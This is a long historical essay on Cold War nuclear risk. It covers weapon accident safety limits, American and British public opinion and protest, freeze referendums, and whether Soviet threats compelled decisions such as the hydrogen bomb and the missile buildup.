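Many early weapons had a removable core of nuclear material, which the crew inserted shortly before use. A crash before then could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, with the nuclear material permanently inside. They were faster to use and easier to maintain, and they exposed workers to less radiation. But only switches and similar devices could now prevent an accident from causing a nuclear explosion.

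The Air Force also kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 on one of these airborne alert missions broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two bombs fell out, each with a yield of 4 megatons, according to the National Security Archive (2022). One broke apart when it hit the ground. The other deployed its parachute and went through most of its normal arming sequence on the way down.

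At Goldsboro, a single switch, still set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion. Under the limit that Walske set seven years later, a switch like this could fail in no more than one in a million such accidents. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, knew of several flights on which shorted wires or human error had left such a switch in the armed position. Nobody can say what the risk at Goldsboro was, but it was almost certainly far above one in a million.

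On January 17, 1966, another B-52, carrying four bombs, collided with its refueling plane near Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off on impact and scattered radioactive material, and the Americans later removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. On January 21, 1968, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and a fire destroyed all four of its bombs. Cleanup crews removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris over four months. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion.

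Wolfgang (2012) writes in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that the United States ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash, and he presents the Walske criteria as a response to Palomares and Thule. But according to Stevens, Walske was already discussing new limits with Sandia in 1967, before the Thule crash, so that crash cannot have started the work on the criteria. The government had begun cutting back airborne alert earlier, after Palomares, seven years into the missile age. Stevens attributes this to rising costs and to the land- and submarine-based missiles that had taken over the most urgent targets. The government was more willing to end the risky flights once it needed the bombers less. It may also have wanted to avoid contaminating another ally's territory.

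Engineers call the conflict between safety and readiness the "always/never" problem. A weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never go off otherwise, but any switch that prevents an accident could also fail and keep the weapon from working when it is needed. In the late 1950s the Army resisted an extra safety switch on missile warheads for this reason. In 1974 a vice president of Sandia warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed safety changes or retirement, and officials mostly delayed. In 1990 only half of American nuclear weapons had the safety features that Sandia had begun developing after 1968. That year, after pressure from Congress and the press, the secretary of defense banned one type of nuclear missile from bombers on alert in peacetime.

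These delays may not have been reckless. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* argues that safety upgrades to nuclear weapons bought far less safety per dollar than other federal spending. The group knows of nobody injured by a nuclear weapon in an accident, except possibly cleanup crews. But a record without injuries is poor evidence about rare accidents that could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

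In practice, the government tolerated accident risks well above its written limits. Comparing the one-in-a-billion limit with the 1 percent estimate for war therefore probably overstates the gap between the two risks, because the limit was a goal and the estimate describes a risk that officials actually lived with.

### Why the accident limits were stricter

Compelled risk is a natural explanation for the remaining gap, because the United States could install better switches without Soviet agreement but could not remove the risk of war on its own.

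The best evidence for this explanation comes from comparing accident limits. The 1957 analysts allowed a ready weapon 200 times the risk of a stored one, although an accidental explosion of either would cause the same damage and public anger. Part of the difference came from their assumption that only a tenth of the weapons would be ready. The rest was a deliberate allowance of about ten times the yearly risk, which they justified by the need to be able to retaliate. This shows that they believed the threat required the extra risk, whether or not they were right.

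Other explanations fit the evidence too. The military would clearly be to blame for an accident, but it could blame the Soviet Union for a war. Engineers could write a requirement for a switch or a warhead, but nobody could write one for how two governments would behave in a crisis. Some officials may also have thought war so unlikely that they saw a much smaller gap between the two dangers.

According to Donnell, the same numerical limits still applied in 2011, two decades after the Soviet Union dissolved. Current policy still requires safety measures to be "consistent with operational requirements", so the trade-off between safety and readiness has outlasted the rivalry that originally justified it.

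## What the public knew, feared and opposed

Officials set limits on accidental explosions in reports that the public never saw. Opinion polls are the main evidence of what the public thought about the danger. Between 1944 and the late 1970s, American pollsters asked roughly 200 times whether people expected another world war, according to *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller, 1979).

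### How likely people thought war was

The most useful series is Gallup's. Its interviewers asked, with small changes in wording, whether people thought the country was "likely to get into another world war" within five years. Tom Smith, a survey researcher at the University of Chicago, first collected the answers for an article on nuclear anxiety in 1988. These figures are from Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*:

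| Date | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1951 (Korean War) | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| August 1959 | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| September 1961 (Berlin crisis) | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| April 1963 | 24% | 58% | 18% |
| June 1965 | 34% | 53% | 12% |

These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. The 1961 figure means that 53 percent of Americans thought war was likely, not that the average American put the chance at 53 percent. The answers also depended heavily on the wording. In the 1940s another pollster, Roper, asked whether there would probably be a big war in the next 25 to 30 years or whether there was "a fairly good chance to avoid it". Fewer people expected war over that period than expected it within ten years when asked the usual question. Mueller concludes that the polls show when fear rose and fell but cannot show how many people really believed war was coming.

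In a few surveys, people estimated the odds of nuclear war. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of American opinion. Respondents in a Pittsburgh study put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one third on average, and those in a Chicago study put it at one half. For someone with 40 years left, those odds work out to about 1 and 1.7 percent a year. Both samples were local, and "one half" may have meant "I don't know". Still, the answers are surprisingly close to the figures that Hellman and others calculated decades later.

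People also had a realistic idea of what a nuclear war would do. The share who rated their chances of surviving one as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in the early 1980s. So the premise that people knew about the risk is fairly well supported for Americans in the 1980s.

### How worried they were

Most people didn't worry much about nuclear war. In a 1954 survey of 6,500 Americans, only 8 percent said war and other world problems worried them most, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Not Many Worry About War*. In 1960, 72 percent told Gallup they would favor a law requiring every community to build public bomb shelters. But when interviewers showed people a list of eight national issues in January 1963, 41 percent picked fallout shelters as the least important. Twenty-four percent picked the danger of a world war as the most important, which put it second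 to communism in the United States.

No national poll measured the fear of war at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. The closest substitute is a survey of 547 people in two Illinois communities, whom researchers had also interviewed that spring. The share who had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the past week rose from 27 to 65 percent. But only 11.5 percent had changed their behavior because of the crisis, and about 4 percent had done anything to protect themselves. Fewer people had thought about death than in the spring. Smith concludes that the public did not panic.

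The survey's interviews ran from October 27 to November 4. On October 28 Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, so many respondents probably already knew that the worst was over. More than half said they were less worried than when they first heard the news. The survey is good evidence that the fear faded quickly, but it may understate how afraid people had been a few days earlier.

### Whether they would risk war

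In 1951, 67 percent of Americans said that the United States should drop an atomic bomb first in an all-out war with Russia, according to Gallup's *Atomic Anxiety 1951*. Because the question was about how to fight a war that had already started, it didn't measure whether people were willing to risk one.

In September 1962, a month before the Cuban missile crisis, Gallup asked whether sending American troops to overthrow Castro was likely to bring about an all-out war with Russia. Of the 51 percent who thought it was, 19 percent wanted to invade, compared with 36 percent of those who thought such a war unlikely. Some people may have called war likely because they already opposed an invasion, but the difference suggests that the risk mattered to respondents.

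The best evidence that the public knowingly accepted the risk comes from a poll Gallup took within hours of Kennedy's speech on October 22. Of 553 adults who had heard the speech, 84 percent approved of the blockade and 4 percent disapproved. Kennedy had just warned them about worldwide nuclear war, so they knew the blockade was dangerous. But he had already decided on it, and his listeners had not heard about alternatives such as trading missiles.

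British opinion was different. During the Berlin crisis, British Gallup asked, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Time reported that 31 percent chose Red, 21 percent preferred nuclear war to communist rule, and 48 percent refused to answer. Time called the question loaded, and the number of refusals suggests that many people agreed. On a plainer question, which may be more informative, only one person in eight thought Berlin was worth a nuclear war. Britain nevertheless belonged to an alliance that was threatening nuclear war over Berlin, so inferring the public's preferences from British policy would have given the wrong answer.

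A partial answer is that someone can think Berlin isn't worth a nuclear war and still think it is worth a 1 percent chance of one. None of these polls asked what chance of nuclear war people would accept, which is the number needed for a benchmark.

### Soviet opinion

Almost no comparable evidence exists for the Soviet Union, where the government controlled the press and public meetings, and no national polling center opened until the late 1980s. The indirect evidence is weak. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists and antiwar organizations, but he was describing his own views, not those of Soviet citizens. The British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) lists a demonstration of 50,000 people in Potsdam among the protests of October 1981. Potsdam was in communist East Germany, where the state decided who could march,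 so the size of the crowd is poor evidence of what people thought. Claims about what "societies" tolerated during the Cold War are therefore mostly claims about the United States and its allies.

### What governments kept secret

Americans knew that their government had thousands of nuclear weapons and roughly what the weapons could do, but they knew much less about how well the government controlled them. Newspapers reported the Goldsboro bomber crash in 1961, but Parker Jones's finding that one switch had prevented a nuclear explosion did not become public until 2013. The false alarm of November 1979 reached the press within days, while Petrov's false alarm in 1983 stayed secret until after the Soviet Union dissolved.

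Secrecy also affected what people learned from the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's approval rating rose from 61 percent in mid-October to 74 percent in November 1962. When Gallup asked what people liked best about his record, 49 percent named Cuba. The account they had been given left out his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. By April 1963, only 5 percent expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. People who believed that standing firm had ended the crisis safely had good reason to support doing so again.

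Governments had some legitimate reasons for secrecy, since anything they told their citizens would also reach the enemy, but they had less creditable reasons too. The military analysts who proposed accident limits in 1957 feared a public backlash, so they at least doubted that the public would tolerate everything the analysts were prepared to allow.

The people in Pittsburgh who gave one-in-three odds already thought the danger was substantial, and the full record of accidents might not have changed their estimate much. But informed acceptance takes more than a good guess at the odds. If a surgeon hides several near-fatal mistakes from a patient who then agrees to an operation, the patient has not given informed consent, even if they guessed the death rate correctly. The British definition of tolerating a risk also requires trust that someone is controlling it properly, and the secret incidents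 were evidence of how well the risk was being controlled.

### The campaign against fallout

The first large public campaign against nuclear risks opposed weapons testing. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and how strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, began appearing in wheat and milk in 1959. Scientists such as Linus Pauling and Barry Commoner warned of leukemia, bone cancer and genetic damage.

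In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Protest was only one of the causes, because Kennedy and Khrushchev also wanted to improve relations after the Cuban crisis. But people had refused to keep living with the risk from fallout, and the governments removed most of that risk, though they did much less to reduce the risk of war. They gave up little by signing, since they could keep their arsenals and test new weapons underground.

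After that, the movement faded. Boyer describes the years from 1963 to 1980 as a time of apathy, and pollsters almost stopped asking whether people expected a world war. The quiet is poor evidence that people found the risk acceptable. Mueller argues that relations between the United States and the Soviet Union improved after 1963, so people may have worried less because they thought the danger had fallen.

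### The missile protests in Europe

In December 1979, NATO decided to place 108 new American Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 new American cruise missiles in Western Europe, while offering to negotiate with the Soviet Union about limiting such weapons. In October 1981, between 250,000 and 300,000 people protested in Bonn, the largest rally in West Germany up to then, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Protest March in Bonn*.

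The protests of October 22, 1983, were larger still. Time's *A peace movement peacefully masses against missiles* reported about 700,000 people in four West German cities and more than 200,000 in London. The Christian Science Monitor's *European peace protesters, buoyed by weekend marches, aim to keep momentum* put the West German total at about a million. It also reported that attempts to blockade an American air base and the defense ministry had failed because too few people came. Many more people were willing to march for a day than to risk arrest. In the Netherlands, a country of 14 million, about 500,000 people marched in The Hague the same month, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*.

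The protests did not stop the missiles, which began to arrive that November, but they did affect the American negotiating position. In 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union gave up its own. According to an article on the History News Network, Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. The administration adopted it largely to weaken the protests, which it would not have needed to do if it had thought the public was content.

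### The freeze referendums

In the United States, a researcher named Randall Forsberg proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal grew into the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, writes that nearly a million people joined its rally in New York on June 12, 1982. That fall, ten states held referendums on a freeze and nine approved it. Arizona was the exception. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, gives vote counts on its pages for Wisconsin, New Jersey, Rhode Island and California:

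| State | Yes | No | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 641,514 | 205,018 | 75.8% |
| New Jersey | 1,250,468 | 643,780 | 66.0% |
| Rhode Island | 169,660 | 119,453 | 58.7% |
| California | 3,871,345 | 3,528,463 | 52.3% |

Across the country, about 18 million people voted on the nuclear freeze, and 10.7 million of them, or 60 percent, supported it, according to the campaign group Nukewatch. This is the closest Americans have come to a direct vote on the nuclear arms race.

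Voters gave up nothing by supporting these measures, though. Wisconsin's called for a "mutual" moratorium "with appropriate verification", and California's only required the governor to write to federal officials. Voters were less enthusiastic about proposals that might have affected local jobs. The same November, Coloradans voted 564,606 to 325,985 against letting taxpayers contribute to a fund for converting the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant to other work, according to Ballotpedia's *1982 ballot measures*. A year later, voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rejected a ban on nuclear weapons research in their city by nearly 3 to 2, as The Christian Science Monitor's *The 'ayes' and 'nays' in state referendums* reported.

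The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one, and the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze. The campaign still worried the White House. David Gergen, its communications director, recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". In April 1982, Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Wittner gives the movement much of the credit for this change and for the arms agreements that followed. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, questions how much credit the movement deserves, but thinks historians of Reagan have underrated the political threat it posed in 1982 and 1983.

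### What the elections showed

National elections provide the best evidence on the other side. West Germans voted in March 1983 knowing that the missiles were due that year. Chancellor Helmut Kohl's Christian Democrats, who supported deploying them if negotiations failed, won 49 percent of the vote, and the Greens, who opposed them outright, won less than 6 percent. In June, Britain's Labour Party campaigned on giving up nuclear weapons and won only 28 percent, its worst share in decades. In 1984 the Democratic Party put the freeze in its platform, and Reagan won 49 of the 50 states.

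All of these elections were about many issues. Britain had recently won the Falklands War and a new party had split the British opposition, while the American economy was growing quickly. The results show that most voters tolerated the nuclear risk in the sense that they did not consider it urgent enough to outweigh everything else. They don't show that voters approved of it.

The elections and referendums are also less contradictory than they look. Polls found about 77 percent support for a mutual freeze but no majority for a unilateral one, and Labour was offering unilateral disarmament. Many Americans wanted both an agreement with the Soviet Union and a president who would be tough with it. *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* (Smith, 1983) reports that they had judged President Carter too soft and were at first happier with Reagan's harder line. *Princess joins rocket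 protest* reported that planes towed banners in October 1983 reading "Rather a missile in the garden than a Russian in the kitchen". People who agreed with that slogan weren't saying that the missile was safe, only that the alternative was worse.

### Why most people did nothing

Few Americans signed a petition, wrote to Congress or gave money to an antinuclear group. They may have found the risk acceptable, but psychologists have offered other explanations. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people had gone emotionally numb because the danger was too terrible to think about. People may also have become used to the danger.

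Fiske compares the average American to a friend of hers who had cancer and a one-third chance of dying from it. The friend seldom worried, believed she could not change the odds, and got on with her life. Some people called her brave and others said she was in denial. Her calm does not show that she found that risk acceptable.

Habituation fits the evidence better than denial, because people readily told interviewers that a nuclear war would probably kill them. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, people became much more pessimistic about surviving a war, yet Fiske found no matching rise in worry or action. Habituation also helps explain why reminders wore off. In November 1983, the television film *The Day After* showed the effects of a nuclear attack on Kansas. Studies found that Americans thought about nuclear war more for a few weeks afterwards but did not change their views on arms control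 or defense spending.

Fiske's main explanation for why most people did not protest is that they felt helpless. Activists held only somewhat stronger antinuclear views than other people. They differed mainly in thinking about nuclear war more often and believing that citizens could help prevent it. If most people thought protest was useless, it made sense for them to stay home, and we can infer little from that about how they felt about the risk. The studies she reviewed cannot prove that helplessness kept people from protesting, because taking part in a campaign might make people more confident that campaigns work.

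Fiske also warns researchers not to assume that everyone secretly shares their alarm. Some people supported deterrence after thinking about it, and "acceptance" may be the right word for them. The surveys don't show how many such people there were, and their behavior looked the same as that of people who had given up.

### Opinion in 2025

Many Americans still expect a nuclear war. In a poll of 1,148 adult citizens from October 30 to November 2, 2025, 46 percent thought the United States was likely to get into one within ten years, and 37 percent thought it unlikely (YouGov, *Most Democrats and one-third of Republicans think it's likely the U.S. will get into a nuclear war*, 2025). About two-thirds worried about experiencing a nuclear war themselves, and half thought the chance of one had grown since 2015. Specialists are much less pessimistic. The median expert in the Forecasting Research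 Institute's survey put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at about 5 percent.

Only a third of Americans said their country's nuclear weapons made them feel safer. Americans were evenly split on whether the United States should dismantle all of its nuclear weapons, with 39 percent in favor and 39 percent opposed. When YouGov asked what nuclear-armed countries in general should do, 56 percent said they should disarm only if every country did, 14 percent said they should keep their weapons, and 12 percent said they should disarm regardless of what others did.

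## How far an adversary forced the risk

Governments during the Cold War largely agreed with the Americans who told YouGov that countries should disarm only if every country did. If a rival really left governments no choice, the risk they ran shows little about what people find acceptable. The records of the main decisions make it possible to check what leaders feared, whether they were right, what they turned down, and how their choices affected the danger.

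A leader can be wrong about a threat and still feel compelled by it. Someone who hands their wallet to a robber with a toy gun hasn't shown that they care little about money, unless someone had told them the gun was a toy. So it matters what advisers told leaders at the time, as well as what historians found out later.

### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

American and British scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. The German project never came close. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British atomic scientists knew as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but the Americans did not believe them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted it around the beginning of December 1944, according to the historian Stan Norris in a comment on Wellerstein's blog post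 *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012). Norris adds that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news so that the scientists would keep working.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he explains that his work lost its purpose once he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project. The reason colleagues most often gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Rotblat's explanation for leaving may be too simple, since Wellerstein reports a biographer's argument that he left partly because the British pushed him out, as Groves distrusted non-British members of their team.

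From December 1944, no nuclear rival forced the United States to continue building the bomb. It continued mainly to defeat Japan, which had no real prospect of building one. Stopping might not have prevented the later arms race, since Soviet spies were already passing on details of the design. But Stalin gave the Soviet project top priority only after Hiroshima, so using the bomb probably led the Soviet Union to build its own sooner.

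### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to put nuclear weapons under international control. An international agency would own and run every dangerous facility in the world, from uranium mines to fuel plants, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Baruch also proposed that no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The Soviet Union wanted to outlaw the weapons first, without that kind of inspection. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the American plan that July "as a whole and in its separate parts".

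Both sides had reason to be afraid. The Americans feared a secret Soviet bomb, and the Soviets were building one. Soviet leaders faced a country that had just destroyed two cities, although its arsenal was much weaker than they could have known. Arneson, who worked on the negotiations and later advised the secretary of state on atomic energy, recalled in an oral history that a physicist who went to Los Alamos to check the stockpile found no complete weapons, only parts that would take a couple of weeks to assemble.

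The United States could have dropped the veto clause or offered to stop making bombs during the talks. Baruch admitted in the early 1960s that the clause had been a mistake. Arneson doubts that the clause made any difference, because the Soviets would not agree to anything that opened up their territory. As an American negotiator, Arneson would be inclined to blame the other side, but he cites Khrushchev, who later wrote that inspection would have revealed how weak the Soviet Union was.

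The best evidence that the risk was forced is that neither government could have ended the arms race alone, and each asked the other to take the larger risk first. The Americans wanted the Soviets to accept inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. The Soviets wanted the Americans to disarm without any way to check that nobody else was building a bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building the "Super", a hydrogen bomb that would get most of its energy from fusing light atoms. It would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as existing bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, whom Oppenheimer chaired, whether to pursue it.

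The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought there was a better than even chance of building the Super, a hydrogen bomb, within five years, but none of the eight members present supported a high-priority effort. In the same report, they asked for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and suggested ways to produce more nuclear material, so they were not against nuclear weapons in general. They opposed the Super because its explosive power had no natural limit, so it could be used only to kill civilians on an enormous scale.

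Six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed the majority statement, which recommended an unconditional promise never to build the hydrogen bomb. They argued that an American program would not deter the Soviets from developing one, and that if the Soviets used it, the American "large stock of atomic bombs" would be enough to retaliate. In the minority statement, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing" but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

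Three of the five atomic energy commissioners also advised President Truman against going ahead. *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), the memorandum their chairman sent him, warned that the Soviets could probably build the weapon in about the same time as the Americans. It also predicted that by 1956 Supers might not let the United States destroy a much larger area than additional ordinary atomic bombs would. The other two commissioners, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, suggested secretly approaching Moscow about international control and building the bomb if that failed. Dean feared that a public renunciation would grant the Soviets "a potential monopoly".

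Strauss soon dropped the idea of trying diplomacy first. His *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949) urged developing the hydrogen bomb at the highest priority, arguing that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back. According to Arneson, the four State Department officials most involved all thought "there really wasn't any choice", because the Soviets would certainly build the bomb if the United States did not.

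Truman also faced pressure from the military and from Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", although History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests he had little doubt about his decision. On January 31, 1950, he announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that work on the bomb would continue. The only reason he gave was his duty to make sure the country could defend itself "against any possible aggressor".

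Truman's actual order was narrower. In the letter to Lilienthal that survives as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), he told the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. But only a test could settle that, so the commission would have to build the weapon. Truman's advisers saw the problem. In a recommendation quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, they raised the question of whether a feasibility program would prejudge "the more fundamental decisions".

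Supporters of the hydrogen bomb were right that the Soviets would try to build one. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* dates the first Soviet proposal to September 1945. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014), the Soviets made the hydrogen bomb a high priority after their 1949 atomic test, to counter what they saw as an American threat. Andrei Sakharov, who led much of the work, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

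Even if the Soviets were going to build a hydrogen bomb anyway, the United States did not necessarily have to build one first. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered what would probably have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice against developing the bomb and the Soviets had continued. The bomb the Soviets tested in August 1953 got some of its energy from fusion but was no more powerful than the 500-kiloton atomic bomb the United States had tested the year before. York assumed that this Soviet test would have set off an American crash program, and that better computers and fusion experiments already under way would have helped it move at least as fast as the real program did.

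| Scenario | First American Super | First Soviet Super |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| American restraint, most probable result | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| American restraint, worst plausible result | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the United States and the Soviet Union would have tested the bomb within months of each other. Producing large numbers of bombs would have taken several more years, and the United States had more factories. York concluded that the fear of disaster was "almost surely wrong".

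York's most probable case is weaker than his worst case because it assumes that the American test of 1952 helped the Soviets, partly through what they could learn from its fallout. Soviet weapon scientists have since said that they learned nothing useful that way. But the worst case, in which the Soviets keep to their actual schedule, is enough to support the argument that they did not force the risk. York also wrote with hindsight. In 1950 nobody in Washington knew how long the Soviets would take, and a later memorandum in State Department files still said it would be "disastrous" if they had a force of about 100 such weapons first.

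Truman and the State Department probably felt compelled to develop the hydrogen bomb. But his own scientific advisers had told him that the atomic arsenal was enough, and nobody put Fermi and Rabi's proposal for a joint pledge not to develop the weapon to Moscow. The decision to develop it did more to increase the harm a war would do than to make war more likely, though the Atomic Energy commissioners also expected it to intensify the arms race.

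### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence analysts warned that the Soviets might have 500 such missiles within a few years. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

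The gap was large and favored the United States. By September 1961, photographs from spy satellites had lowered the estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the real number was probably about four. The United States by then had dozens of intercontinental missiles on land, 80 shorter-range missiles on submarines, and well over 1,000 bombers.

Kennedy could have waited for better information before expanding the force. McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, but the White House disowned the remark. The administration built 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles and settled on that number only after satellites had disproved the gap. In his 1967 speech on deterrence, McNamara acknowledged that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were planning. He still defended the 1961 decision as insurance against what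 they might have built.

That defense is reasonable for early 1961, but it doesn't explain the size of the American stockpile, which grew from about 5,500 warheads in 1957 to about 22,000 in 1961. Most of the new warheads were not for long-range missiles. The buildup also probably made the next crisis more likely. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, publicly described how far ahead the United States was. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to make up for the Soviet Union's disadvantage.

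### How many weapons deterrence needed

Under a policy of minimum deterrence, a country keeps only enough warheads to destroy some of an attacker's cities after absorbing a surprise attack, which does not necessarily require thousands. The number depends on how many weapons would survive and how much damage would deter the attacker. It depends on the size of the attacker's arsenal only if the attacker could use those weapons to destroy the country's force before it was launched.

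The US Navy argued for something like this in the late 1950s, when it proposed relying mainly on missile submarines. The Pentagon itself estimated in the 1960s that 100 delivered warheads would kill 37 million people, which also suggests that a few hundred survivable weapons would have been plenty. Bundy wrote in 1969 that no sane leader would choose a course that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of his own cities.

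China came closest to testing whether a small nuclear force was enough. For more than 40 years after its first test in 1964, it had at most a few hundred warheads, most of them stored separately from the missiles. For much of that time, only about 20 of its missiles could reach most of the United States. The two superpowers had tens of thousands of weapons between them, and neither attacked China. But in 1969, during fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, Soviet officials hinted at strikes on Chinese nuclear sites, and China's leaders were alarmed enough to leave Beijing. China has since expanded its force to about 600 warheads, which suggests its current leaders no longer consider the smaller force enough.

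The reductions after 1986 are a second test. That year the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. By 2025 it had about 12,000, and nobody had used a nuclear weapon against either country. The cuts show that about 50,000 of the warheads were unnecessary once relations had improved, when the two sides still had enough left to destroy each other many times over. They don't show that deep cuts would have been safe in 1962, because the Cold War ended during the same period.

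Keeping nuclear weapons ready to launch quickly made sense in the 1950s, when a surprise attack might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Once the United States had submarines that the Soviets could not find, it could have waited out an attack and still retaliated. But it still kept its land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes, which is what made false alarms so dangerous. It did so largely because the missiles were vulnerable and some of their targets were Soviet weapons.

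In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert and withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons, without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. By then the Soviet Union was falling apart, so Bush risked less than Kennedy would have by doing the same.

Supporters of larger nuclear forces had a serious argument, because the United States had promised to defend Western Europe as well as itself. A president might not sacrifice New York to avenge Hamburg, so American planners wanted nuclear weapons they could use in smaller numbers against Soviet armies. Matching those armies with conventional forces would have cost much more. Lilienthal had complained to Truman in 1949 that many Americans saw the atomic stockpile as "a relatively cheap and easy solution" to their military problems. The Soviet threat forced the West to defend itself,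 but Western governments chose to rely on nuclear weapons because they were cheaper.

### Countries that gave up the bomb

Most countries have never had nuclear weapons, and some gave them up or stopped short of building them. Sweden, a neutral country close to the Soviet Union, worked on a bomb from the 1940s and abandoned the effort in the 1960s, partly because of the cost and opposition at home. It also expected American help, since Swedish officers had secretly prepared to cooperate with NATO in a war.

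South Africa built six bombs in the 1980s, when it was internationally isolated and fighting Cuban and Soviet-backed forces in Angola. It dismantled them around 1990, after the Cubans had agreed to leave and as white minority rule was ending. It had no nuclear ally to protect it, but it had much less to fear than before.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads in 1991 and sent them all to Russia by 1996. In return, the United States, Britain and Russia promised in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Many people have concluded that a country should never give up nuclear weapons. Bill Clinton, who had pressed Ukraine to agree, said in 2023 that Ukrainians did not believe Russia would have attacked if Ukraine had kept its weapons.

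They may be right, but Ukraine never had a working deterrent to give up. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years and a lot of money to gain control of the weapons, while Russia and the United States were both pressing it to stop. Other countries have drawn different lessons from the invasion. Sweden gave up its neutrality and joined NATO in 2024, which formally placed it under American nuclear protection. South Korea already has that protection, yet about 70 percent of South Koreans say in polls that they want their country to have its own bomb.

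These cases partly support the view that restraint depended on other countries' weapons. Sweden, West Germany and Japan could go without a bomb because they expected the United States to help. If the United States had disarmed, some of them would probably have built their own, and the world might have had 15 or 20 nuclear powers, so their restraint doesn't prove that nobody needed a deterrent. But the American promise to defend them was what protected these countries, and it's hard to see why keeping that promise required 31,000 warheads. Britain and France each deterred the Soviet Union with a few hundred, although they too had American support.

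### Arms control since New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months while the two talked about a new deal. Lewis and Stein saw little agreement about what that deal might contain.

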